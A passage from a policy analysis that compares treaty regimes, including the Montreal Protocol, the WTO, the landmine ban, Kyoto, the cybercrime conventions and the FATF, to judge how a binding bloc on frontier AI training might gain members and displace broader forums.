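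The Montreal Protocol originally covered five CFCs and three halons, which are used to fight fires. Industrialised countries had to halve their production and consumption of the CFCs from 1986 levels by the late 1990s and stop increasing their production and consumption of the halons. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year had ten more years to comply.

The founders also required at least eleven states to ratify the protocol before it could enter into force. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16*, those states together had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. This is a rule about coverage, the first of the six conditions in the previous section, and it meant that eleven small countries could not bring the protocol into force on their own.

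| Country or region | Consumption in 1986 | Consumption in 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 364,000 | about 0 | −100% |
| European Community/Union | 343,000 | 39,700 | −88% |
| Japan | 135,000 | 19,700 | −85% |
| Russia | 129,000 | 32,600 (1993) | −75% |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 | +95% |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 | +15% |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 | +193% |

*Tons of CFCs and halons, weighted by how much ozone they destroy. Source: OECD.*

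The OECD gives 1986 consumption figures for 20 countries and regions. The United States and the European Community made up about 62% of the total, so they needed at least one more large consumer to start the protocol. With Japan, the share was about 73%. China and India together made up only about 4%, so a few rich economies could do so without them. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989.

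The Montreal Protocol's early members could not ignore China and India for long. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, cites an estimate, made at the time, that the two countries would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. An AI bloc could have the same problem if it considered only current frontier training and its rules did not cover countries that were quickly building data centres.

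### What outsiders lost, and why they joined

Article 4 restricted trade with countries outside the protocol. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, the members had to:

- ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force
- draw up a list of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban those too
- decide within five years whether to restrict goods that manufacturers had made with the chemicals, even if none remained in the product.

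From 1993, the protocol also barred its developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-parties, and later amendments extended this ban to all members. Members could exempt a non-party from the import bans if it showed that it was complying with the controls, so the restrictions penalised countries more for their conduct than for failing to sign.

South Korea is the best evidence that these threats had an effect. It was close to making enough CFCs for its own needs, with domestic production rising from 36% of consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990. It also expected the cost of switching to exceed the financial help on offer. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and its factories used CFCs to clean components. The protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets, and South Korea joined in 1992.

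The members never imposed the restriction that worried South Korea's electronics exporters, because their technical panel found in 1993 that detecting traces of CFCs in such goods would cost far more than it was worth. A credible threat, or just uncertainty about one, may have been enough of a reason to join. The OECD also lists public concern, technical help, the ten-year delay and signals from multinational companies that CFCs were being phased out as motives for joining.

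Trade restrictions were less of a threat to China and India, which could produce the chemicals for their large home markets. DeSombre argues that the two countries could have formed the core of a separate trading bloc, where other countries could have bought CFCs. Both governments made clear that they would not join without adequate funding.

Before the London talks in 1990, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among developing countries to have joined the Montreal Protocol. In London, the protocol's members agreed on a fund to pay developing countries' additional costs of compliance, with $160 million for 1991–93 and a further $80 million to cover China and India. China joined in June 1991, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, and India followed in 1992.

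The jump in membership after 1990 is only weak evidence that payment mattered more than penalties, because the first import bans took effect in January 1990 and developing countries had little reason to hurry before then. The explicit demand from China and India is stronger evidence for the fund. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the fund from those of the trade measures, and suggests that they worked in sequence. The fund brought in the two largest holdouts, and their entry left the remaining countries with few places to trade. Each new member made staying out more expensive, as with the joining threshold in the previous section.

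Paying developing countries to close factories could also encourage them to build more. DeSombre notes that these countries could legally increase production until their own controls began in 1999, and could expect the fund to pay for closing the new factories. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's executive committee changed its rules to stop this, but China still came to produce 90% of the world's halons.

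Companies also had reasons to want the treaty. American manufacturers expected strict domestic rules whatever happened abroad, and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so they were worth developing only if customers had to buy them, and the protocol created that market. DuPont had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980 and resumed in 1986, when negotiations were already under way, so the treaty's success can't be explained only by a replacement being ready.

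The Montreal Protocol's controls on CFCs eventually achieved more than their founders intended. By 2010 all 142 developing countries in the protocol had phased out CFCs and halons, according to the International Science Council. In the 1990s smugglers traded an estimated 20,000 tonnes of the chemicals a year, and Russia missed its deadlines, but membership did not collapse as it does in the simplest models of climate agreements.

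### Was this displacement?

Measured only by where governments made new commitments, the Montreal Protocol overtook the Vienna Convention almost at once. The convention's parties met in 1989 and 1991, while the protocol's parties met every year from 1989 to 1992, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). At their meetings, the protocol's parties turned the halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out by 1996 in industrialised countries. They could do this quickly because the protocol has an unusual procedure for "adjustments". A two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the change binds every party six months after formal notification, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that states must ratify.

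But the convention's parties had written it so that protocols could follow, and it did not lose work they had wanted it to keep. It remained the legal basis for research and for new protocols. A state can't join a protocol without joining the convention, so every country that the protocol attracted became a party to both, and each treaty now has 198 parties.

The *Status of Ratification* table lists 46 signatories for the protocol and 28 for the convention, so the protocol was not clearly the smaller agreement at the start. Its original group was small compared with its later membership, but that group had not broken away from a larger body.

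The AI summits have no equivalent of Article 8. A binding bloc could call its treaty a continuation of the summits, but no summit text would give the bloc's rules a legal basis or make its new members participants in the summits. The ozone case therefore shows more about how a strict agreement can grow than about what would happen to an independent forum alongside it.

### Trade: optional codes, then a single package

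The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 contained the main rules of world trade for almost half a century. A member that lowered a tariff for one country generally had to lower it for all the others, a principle called most-favoured-nation treatment. By the 1970s tariffs had fallen a long way, and the United States and the European Community wanted rules on other barriers, such as subsidies, technical standards and government purchasing. Many developing countries did not, and they had enough votes to block an amendment.

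The governments that wanted these rules therefore wrote them as separate agreements, the Tokyo Round codes of 1979. Each code bound only its signatories, most of them industrialised countries.

Countries that did not sign a GATT code lost little. GATT's members confirmed in November 1979 that the codes did not reduce non-signatories' existing rights, including most-favoured-nation treatment. For example, if Europe adopted a fairer way of valuing goods at customs, an exporter from a country outside that code could benefit too. But the parties to the code on government purchasing opened contracts only to one another, and the United States reserved one safeguard against anti-subsidy duties for countries that had accepted the subsidies code or similar commitments. Still, many developing countries stayed out of the codes until the 1990s.

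The next negotiations, the Uruguay Round, began in 1986 and ended in 1994 with the agreement to create the World Trade Organization. This time governments had to accept nearly everything as a single package. The package covered most of the subjects of the old codes, plus agriculture, textiles, services and intellectual property. It also included GATT 1994, a new version of the 1947 treaty that was legally distinct from the original.

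That legal distinction gave the United States and the European Community their leverage. They joined the new organisation and left the 1947 agreement, which ended their duty under it to give most-favoured-nation treatment to countries that refused the package. A developing country could no longer keep its old rights in the two largest markets by remaining only in the 1947 agreement. This is the "go-it-alone power" that Lloyd Gruber described in North American free trade, on a much larger scale.

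Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) explains how governments could consent to a result that left them worse off, even in an institution that decided by consensus. In law-based bargaining, governments rely on their equal legal rights and each can block a result that harms it, so consensus should leave nobody worse off. In power-based bargaining, large states use advantages from outside the rules, such as the size of their markets, and some governments may accept a harmful result because refusing would be worse still. Steinberg found that governments launched trade rounds through law-based bargaining but closed them, and created the binding rules, through power-based bargaining.

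The WTO opened on 1 January 1995 with 76 members, and nearly all the remaining members of GATT joined within about two years. The 1947 agreement ended at the close of 1995. Of the three histories, this is the clearest case of a new forum replacing an old one, although the WTO kept GATT's staff, its Geneva headquarters and much of its text. GATT's members moved together into a stricter version of the same forum.

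The 1979 trade codes and the 1994 package are useful to compare because they involved the same leading states and several of the same subjects. Countries lost little by ignoring the codes, and many did, but almost all joined the single package, which they could not ignore. This fits the theory that whether a binding group grows depends on how much countries lose by being excluded. But the threat of exclusion can't explain the whole difference. The package also offered some countries things they wanted, such as an end to quotas on textile exports, and many governments had begun to open their economies in the 1980s for their own reasons.

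An AI bloc could copy this move only if it could withdraw something that other countries relied on. GATT's members relied on a legal right to sell in the American and European markets. The AI summits give participants no comparable right, so the bloc would have to restrict something its members supply to other countries, such as advanced chips. The United States and the European Community also accounted for a large share of world trade, so their success is weak evidence of what eight or ten middle-sized states could do.

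### Landmines: a ban without the major military powers

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, and one of its protocols covers mines. Antipersonnel mines explode when a person steps on or touches them, often years after the fighting has ended, and by the early 1990s a coalition of non-governmental organisations was demanding a complete ban. The convention's parties revised the mines protocol in 1995 and 1996, but they worked by consensus, so any government that wanted to keep its mines could block a ban. In May 1996 they agreed on technical limits instead. For example, armies had to use mines that metal detectors could find, and some mines had to disable themselves after a time. Governments could postpone some of these requirements for nine years.

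Governments that wanted to ban landmines negotiated a treaty outside the existing forum, where vetoes had held up progress. In October 1996 Canada hosted about 50 of them in Ottawa, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had yet to negotiate. Austria prepared a draft. A core of small and medium-sized states, including Norway, Belgium and South Africa, led the talks and worked closely with campaigners. At the final conference in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, so no single state had a veto. The United States sought exceptions, especially for the defence of South Korea, and did not sign when the others refused. In December, 122 governments signed.

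The Mine Ban Treaty bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines and entered into force on 1 March 1999, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). Members must also clear mined land and help victims. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the treaty could enter into force once 40 countries had ratified it, regardless of how many of the world's mines they owned. The founders could therefore start quickly without the largest military powers, but they had no assurance that the rules would ever cover most of the weapons.

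A country that stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty faced no trade sanctions and lost no access to anything its army needed, though it was likely to be criticized by campaigners and other governments. Membership still reached 166 states by December 2025, so a binding group can attract most of the world's countries without serious penalties for staying out. Many of those members had little military use for mines and gave up little by joining. The 35 states now outside include China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026).

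Members have measurably changed their conduct. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their landmine stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, and 157 of the 162 current members report holding none. Human Rights Watch helped to found the campaign for the ban and contributes to its monitoring, so it isn't a neutral judge of the treaty's value, though that monitoring also records members' violations.

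The effect on outsiders is harder to judge. Of the 35 non-members, 15 produce antipersonnel mines or keep the option open, and the other 20 apparently do neither. We don't know how many of those 20 would have made mines without the treaty. American policy moved towards the ban for long periods, although the United States never joined. But the Biden administration decided in 2024 to transfer antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on American use in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The ban may have influenced outsiders mainly when they had little need for the weapon.

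The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons remained in use after the Ottawa treaty banned antipersonnel mines. Its revised mines protocol still binds the United States, Russia, China and India, which have not joined the ban, and its parties have since used the convention for other subjects, including talks on autonomous weapons. The Ottawa treaty became the main standard on antipersonnel mines for most states, while the older convention remained the forum for those that refused a ban. The AI summits could end up in a similar position if a bloc adopted strict rules without the United States or China.

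### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No state had left the Ottawa treaty before Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025. Finland and Poland followed in early 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. All five cited the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. The treaty does not permit suspension, and a member at war can't complete a withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine remains legally bound. It has nonetheless produced and used new antipersonnel mines, including types that drones can drop.

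Among the departing states, Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Together, these would equal about 29% of all the mines that members have destroyed under the treaty.

In terms of the joining threshold, complying with the Mine Ban Treaty became much more burdensome for states near Russia, while being outside it carried almost no disadvantage. The treaty's wide membership could not make up for the absence of Russia, the country whose conduct mattered most to them. Most states under less pressure have stayed, and some have still joined, including the Marshall Islands and Tonga in 2025. Lebanon joined in May 2026 during an armed conflict, although its government had earlier given insecurity as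 a reason for staying out, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

The departure of five of the treaty's 166 members is more serious than the 3% figure suggests, because a ban on weapons matters most to states that expect to fight. The rise in casualties, however, is poor evidence that the treaty is failing. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but about half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members. Some of the victims were refugees who had returned to land that was already mined.

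The ozone rules were better protected against reversal than the landmine ban. Once a factory had switched from CFCs to a substitute, its owners had little reason to switch back, and most of their suppliers and customers had changed too. An army can start buying mines again within a few years. Limits on AI training look more like the landmine ban, since a developer that keeps its chips and staff could resume a large training run soon after its government left an agreement.

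### What three chosen cases can and cannot show

This section includes these three cases because the smaller agreement in each became the main one, so they can show how this happens but not how often. The Kyoto Protocol and the treaty banning nuclear weapons also began with a committed group of states, but neither became the main agreement in its field.

Studying only successes can also make a useless tactic look effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups of states try trade penalties and another 20 try without them, and three groups in each set succeed. The success rate is 15% either way. A historian who studied only the three successes with penalties might recommend penalties because all three groups had used them.

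A few cases can disprove a claim that something never happens. GATT shows that a forum with wide membership and almost fifty years of history can be replaced within two years. The Ottawa treaty shows that a treaty can gain wide membership without high coverage or heavy losses for excluded states. Those conditions may still be necessary to change what the most powerful states do. The landmine record is consistent with that, but one case can't establish it.

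Comparing different stages of the same case is more informative than listing successes, because much of the setting stays the same. Examples include comparing the Tokyo Round trade codes of 1979 with the Uruguay Round package of 1994, or the Montreal Protocol before and after its fund was created. In both examples, though, several things changed at the same time.

DeSombre warns against treating even the ozone agreements, the best of these successes, as a model. Scientists could settle the main uncertainty about ozone fairly quickly, and the harmful chemicals were specific and artificial, with limited uses. Some of their manufacturers could also profit from selling replacements. Frontier AI has far more uses than CFCs did, and its risks are harder to measure. Companies that sell safety testing or secure chips might profit from strict rules, but a developer that gave up a large training run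 would not necessarily have a substitute to sell.

The cases also give some idea of how long such agreements take. The Ottawa treaty was the fastest, entering into force 29 months after the first conference in Canada. The ozone negotiators needed almost four years after the Vienna Convention to bring a protocol into force, even though they already had a legal framework and the discovery of the ozone hole had alarmed the public. In trade, 15 years passed between the optional codes and the single package.

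## Binding agreements that did not take over

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the treaty banning nuclear weapons and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime are all legally binding, but none of them became the main agreement in its field. The European Union also passed a law to charge foreign airlines for their emissions, then suspended it for most international flights before the first payments came due. By contrast, governments around the world have rewritten their banking laws to satisfy the Financial Action Task Force, an informal body whose rules are not binding under international law.

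These cases help show whether small agreements grew because they were legally binding or because staying out was expensive. The ozone and trade agreements had both features, so either could have drawn countries in.

### The Kyoto Protocol: a shrinking share of world emissions

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 with a design close to that of the Montreal Protocol. Both came under an existing framework convention, and both put binding limits on industrialised countries first. But unlike the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto did not restrict trade with countries outside the agreement. To enter into force, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Montreal Protocol's threshold was instead based on the whole world's consumption of ozone-depleting substances.

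The United States, which produced about 36% of industrialised countries' emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol could then take effect only if Russia, which produced about 17%, ratified it. Russia did so in 2004, after the EU agreed to support its entry into the WTO. The protocol took effect in February 2005 with no limits on emissions from the United States, China or India.

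Countries appeared to comply very well with the Kyoto Protocol. According to the UN climate secretariat's *Kyoto’s Second Phase Emission Reductions Achievable But Greater Ambition Needed*, the 37 countries with targets for 2008–12 cut their emissions by more than 22% from 1990 levels, against an average target of 5%. Much of that fall came from the collapse of heavy industry in former communist countries in the early 1990s, years before the protocol was agreed.

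Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it could avoid this by refusing a target for that period or by withdrawing. Canada, which was far above its limit, gave notice in 2011 and left a year later without paying anything. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but took no new targets.

The second period ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that set its targets, reproduced in Asia Pacific Energy Portal's *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*, includes an EU offer to deepen its cut to 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts and developing countries contributed adequately. This was only a small reward for joining, since each country would receive just its share of the benefit from Europe's extra cuts. The amendment also needed acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's parties, most of which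 had no targets themselves. Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reported that Nigeria supplied the 144th acceptance within hours of the deadline. The second-period targets became international law on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

The campaign group AirClim (2024) argues that Kyoto was not a failure. It reports that countries with second-period targets cut their emissions by 28% between 1990 and 2020, compared with 15% for the other industrialised countries and 19% for all industrialised countries together. Emissions from developing countries rose by 150% and world emissions by 50%.

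| Group | Emissions in 1990 | Emissions in 2020 | Share in 1990 | Share in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with second-period targets | 18 | 13 | 18% | 9% |
| Other industrialised countries | 41 | 35 | 41% | 23% |
| Developing countries | 41 | 102 | 41% | 68% |
| World | 100 | 150 | 100% | 100% |

*World emissions in 1990 = 100. Calculated from AirClim's rounded percentages, so the results are approximate.*

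The countries with targets lost half of their share of world emissions, mostly because emissions grew elsewhere. If their emissions had stayed at 18, their share would still have dropped to about 12%. An agreement on AI training could lose coverage in the same way. If its members began with half of the world's frontier computing power and added none while outsiders tripled theirs, its coverage would fall to 25% even if no member left.

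The Paris Agreement of 2015 took over from Kyoto. It is also a treaty, but each country chooses its own target and is legally required to submit a plan and report on it, not to achieve the target. Almost every state joined, and the agreement entered into force in less than a year. No country has had a Kyoto target since 2020, and governments now announce new climate commitments under Paris. This is displacement as defined in the first section, except that the broader, looser agreement displaced the narrower, stricter one.

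A less demanding agreement can still lose members. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Wide membership is also not evidence that the looser agreement cuts emissions faster.

### The nuclear ban treaty: 75 parties and no warheads

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the development, possession and use of nuclear weapons. Governments adopted it in 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. It has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026.

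More than a third of the world's states are parties to the nuclear weapons ban, but it covers none of the existing weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them in Russia and the United States.

The ban treaty supplements the older and much broader Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being, requires them to pursue disarmament, and forbids its other members to acquire any. In return, it promises those members help with civilian nuclear energy. Nearly every state belongs, with Israel, India and Pakistan among the exceptions. A non-nuclear state that joined the ban had usually agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the NPT decades earlier, so it had to change little.

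The NPT's review conferences, which are supposed to agree on further steps every five years, have been failing. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the latest conference broke down in May 2026. Negotiators could not agree on a text even after removing a reference to Iran's non-compliance, all mention of North Korea's nuclear programme, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty that limited their arsenals until February.

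The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also ended without agreement. Governments did not adopt the ban until 2017, so it can't have caused the 2015 failure, and the disputes of 2026 were about Iran, North Korea and relations between the great powers. The broad forum declined while a stricter agreement existed, but the evidence that the agreement displaced the forum is poor. The NPT's obligations also remain in force whether or not a conference reaches agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres still called the treaty the cornerstone of nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation after the May conference, according to *UN chief 'disappointed' after nuclear treaty conference fails to reach agreement* (Aydogan, 2026).

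Supporters of the ban see some influence on nuclear-armed states. Melissa Parke of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law, both from around the time of the review conference. These would benefit the victims, but neither limits any arsenal, and the timing alone doesn't show that the conference caused them. The parties also agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help. The NPT conferences had not done this useful work, so the two treaties have partly divided the subject between them.

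The Ottawa landmine treaty had similar backers to the nuclear ban and also had no penalties for countries that stayed out, yet it reached 166 members, while the nuclear ban has 75. Most NATO countries gave up antipersonnel mines, but none has joined the nuclear ban, because their defence relies on American nuclear weapons. Public pressure was apparently enough when complying required little sacrifice, but not when governments believed their survival was at stake.

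A frontier AI treaty among states that train no frontier models would have the same defect as the nuclear ban. It could attract many members quickly because most of them would not have to change what they do.

### The cybercrime conventions: outsiders wrote their own treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001. Its parties must criminalise acts such as hacking and computer fraud, preserve electronic evidence, and help one another's investigators. The United States, Japan and Canada helped write it, and membership has slowly grown to about 80 states.

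Russia never joined the convention. It objected to a clause that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if a person with legal authority over the data consents. Many other governments disliked being asked to adopt a text they had not helped write. A state outside the Council of Europe also needs an invitation to join, which requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The convention therefore only partly met the openness condition, one of the six conditions for displacement.

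Countries that did not join lost little. They could still request evidence through older legal assistance treaties, although this was often slow. In 2019 Russia proposed that the UN negotiate a new convention, and the General Assembly agreed by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. By December 2024 opposition had weakened enough for the Assembly to adopt the finished text without a vote.

Seventy-two countries signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi in October 2025 (VietnamPlus, *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*). Indonesia signed in September 2026 (Lai, *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*, 2026). By October, 95 countries had signed, according to a Russian prosecution official quoted in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026).

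The UN Convention against Cybercrime gained more signatures in a year than the Budapest Convention gained parties in two decades. But signatories become parties only once they ratify, and the UN convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Vietnam was only the third country to ratify, in April 2026, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. One expert suggested in VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* that some countries may wait to see what the major powers do.

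It is too early to say that either convention has displaced the other. France, the United Kingdom and other parties to the Budapest Convention have also signed the UN convention, whose list of offences borrows heavily from the older treaty. The Budapest drafters have therefore spread many of their rules to countries that refused their treaty, but they are no longer the only people writing rules on the subject. The UN convention also lets states share evidence on a much wider range of serious crimes, and human rights groups fear governments will use this power against critics.

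Governments drafted both conventions as binding treaties, so legal force does not explain why states preferred one to the other. The conventions differ in who wrote the rules and who could join. If eight or ten states wrote AI rules in private and then offered them to everyone else, the excluded governments would have a similar reason to start again at the UN.

### Aviation: a European law revived the UN body

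The Kyoto Protocol left emissions from international flights to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body. ICAO's members discussed the subject for years without agreeing on a charge or limit. In 2008 the EU decided to act alone and extend its emissions trading system, from January 2012, to every flight into or out of Europe, whichever airline operated it. An airline flying from San Francisco to London would need one allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide emitted along the whole route, including the part over the United States and the Atlantic.

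This was a small group with binding rules and a serious penalty for staying out, because an airline could avoid the charge only by giving up its European routes. The EU's highest court upheld the law, but China told its airlines not to comply, and the US Congress authorized the government to forbid American airlines from complying. In late 2012, the EU suspended the charge on flights between Europe and other regions to give ICAO time to negotiate, a decision known as "stop the clock".

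In 2016, ICAO's members agreed on a global scheme called CORSIA. Airlines in the scheme offset their emissions above a baseline, now 85% of 2019 emissions, by buying credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere. The agreement followed more than a decade of little progress, and came eight years after the European law and four years after its suspension. The European threat probably made the broad forum more active, as the theory of contested multilateralism would predict, but we can't know what ICAO would have done without it.

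The revived forum produced a much weaker rule. CORSIA credits cost about $10–22 a ton and EU allowances cost €66–93, according to Brazzola's *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (2026). If flights in the scheme emitted as much as in 2019, an airline would have to offset only 15 of every 100 tons and would pay at most $330. Under the European system, it would pay at least €6,600 for the same 100 tons. Brazzola also notes that CORSIA covers only about 60% of international aviation emissions, because it is voluntary until 2027 and China, India, Brazil and Russia have not taken part.

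The dispute has now reopened. EU law required the European Commission to assess CORSIA by 1 July 2026 and to propose new legislation if the scheme fell short, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe* (2026). One test was whether participating countries accounted for more than 70% of international aviation emissions. On 17 July the Commission concluded that CORSIA had not met the requirements. It proposed that, from 2029, the EU charge flights leaving Europe for destinations within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt.

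That circle includes Istanbul and Dubai but excludes every destination in the United States and China. The Commission describes the plan as a way to support international cooperation while pricing more emissions. Brazzola observes that it leaves out the routes that would be politically hardest to include. Aoife O'Leary of the campaign group Opportunity Green told GreenAir News that the plan reflected "who holds the power over EU aviation policy". The Commission also offers to deduct what airlines spend on CORSIA, so that they do not pay twice, and to reduce the charge again if a 2032 review finds that the global scheme works.

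Even this limited plan has met resistance. ICAO (2026) said the plan would undermine the only global measure on the subject. The US Department of Transportation was "deeply concerned", although the plan affects no American route. In November, Saudi Arabia and Qatar opposed the extension at ICAO's assembly, according to airliners.de's *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* (2026). Some EU governments are also reluctant, and a group of them defended the existing split in a Council of the EU document. Under that split, the European system covers flights inside Europe and CORSIA covers the rest. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal.

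The exclusion cost should be measured after accounting for how outsiders respond. Europe could make it expensive for a Chinese airline to ignore its rules, but China could retaliate economically if Europe enforced them. A bloc that controlled advanced chips would need to consider what its targets could withhold in return, such as minerals or aircraft orders.

### Two informal bodies with influence over outsiders

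The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no founding treaty. Exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London in the mid-1970s, after India tested a nuclear device made using a reactor supplied by Canada. They agreed on guidelines for what they would sell and on what conditions. The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences, and no court can enforce them between members.

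An importer that ignores the guidelines can still lose a great deal, because the members include nearly all the major suppliers. In 1992 the group decided that most countries without recognised nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors before they could buy reactors or fuel. India had refused to do this for decades. To get an exemption in 2008, it agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, put more of the civilian ones under inspection, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

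But India kept its weapons, and the United States had pressed the other members to grant the exemption. The guidelines changed India's conduct, but members also applied them differently because India was an important partner and market. China has since supplied reactors to Pakistan, arguing that an older agreement allowed it. An informal group can adapt its rules quickly, but its strongest members can also bend them.

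The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, works in a similar way. It has about 40 members, but over 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, mostly through regional bodies. Its evaluators examine a country's laws and how well they work. If they find serious weaknesses, the FATF may put the country on its public "grey list", with an agreed plan and deadlines for fixing them. Countries with the worst problems go on a "black list", and the FATF can ask governments to take countermeasures against them.

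Côte d'Ivoire joined the FATF grey list in October 2024. Over the next two years it strengthened its supervision of banks, made it easier to find out who owns a company, and increased prosecutions, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). FATF inspectors visited to check that the reforms were working, and Côte d'Ivoire left the list on 30 October 2026. Bulgaria, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of Congo left on the same day after completing their own plans. Because the reforms followed an externally agreed checklist, they are better evidence of changed conduct than most declarations. Some governments may have wanted the reforms anyway.

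Grey-listing can lead foreign banks to check a country's transactions more closely, which adds delay and expense. This moderate penalty does not always work quickly. Vietnam, which was among the first three states to ratify the UN cybercrime convention, has made such slow progress on its FATF plan that FATF's members warned in October of further steps if it had not improved by February 2027.

Iran shows most clearly how the informal FATF relates to binding treaties. It has moved to ratify UN conventions against organised crime and the financing of terrorism. But the FATF judged Iran's reservations to them too broad and kept it on the black list, as Head Topics' *FATF Perbarui Daftar Yurisdiksi Berisiko Tinggi Tanpa Perubahan* (2026) reported. Accepting the treaties in law did not restore Iran's access to foreign banks, because that access depended on the FATF, which has no legal authority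 over Iran.

### Legal force or exclusion cost?

| Agreement or body | Binding in international or EU law? | Cost of staying out or refusing to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Yes | Almost none | The Paris Agreement took over |
| Nuclear ban treaty | Yes | Almost none | 75 parties, none with nuclear weapons |
| Budapest Convention | Yes | Slower access to evidence | About 80 parties and a rival UN convention |
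| EU charge on foreign flights | Yes | High, but large states could retaliate | Suspended for routes outside Europe in 2012 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | No | Loss of nuclear imports | Main rules on nuclear exports |
| Financial Action Task Force | No | Slower and costlier banking | Main standards on money laundering |

Legal force was not sufficient in these cases, and the two informal bodies became influential without it. The results fit better with how much countries stood to lose by being excluded. The comparison between Kyoto and Montreal is the most useful, because the two protocols had very similar legal designs and only Montreal restricted trade with outsiders. However, fossil fuels were far harder to replace than CFCs, so Kyoto might have failed even with trade restrictions. In Nordhaus's model of a climate club, a modest tariff worked at low carbon prices but not at high ones, which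 suggests that the effect of trade restrictions would have depended on how much Kyoto required.

The penalty for staying outside an agreement does not fully explain whether it succeeds. Most countries joined the landmine treaty even though it barely penalised outsiders, largely because complying demanded little of them. The EU's charge on airlines failed despite a large penalty because of the threat of retaliation. Adding these two factors makes the theory more accurate, but also easier to fit to any outcome after the fact. A fairer test would be to record, before the outcome is known, what members have authorised themselves to withhold and what outsiders could withhold in return.

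A forum's coverage is also difficult to separate from how much outsiders lose by being excluded. The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group sold most of the world's nuclear technology, and the G7 countries, which set up the FATF, contained most of the leading financial centres. Both groups could put pressure on outsiders because their members already accounted for so much of the activity. A group of small states that copied the FATF's methods would probably have little effect.

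### The best case for legal force

The strongest reply is that the informal bodies depend on binding domestic law rather than treaties. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that an American bank's duties come from US statutes, regulations and sanctions, and that a FATF listing does not replace them. A bank that ignores those duties can face heavy fines. Without such laws, a grey list would be little more than published criticism. The Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly relies on national export controls, under which a company can be prosecuted for an illegal sale.

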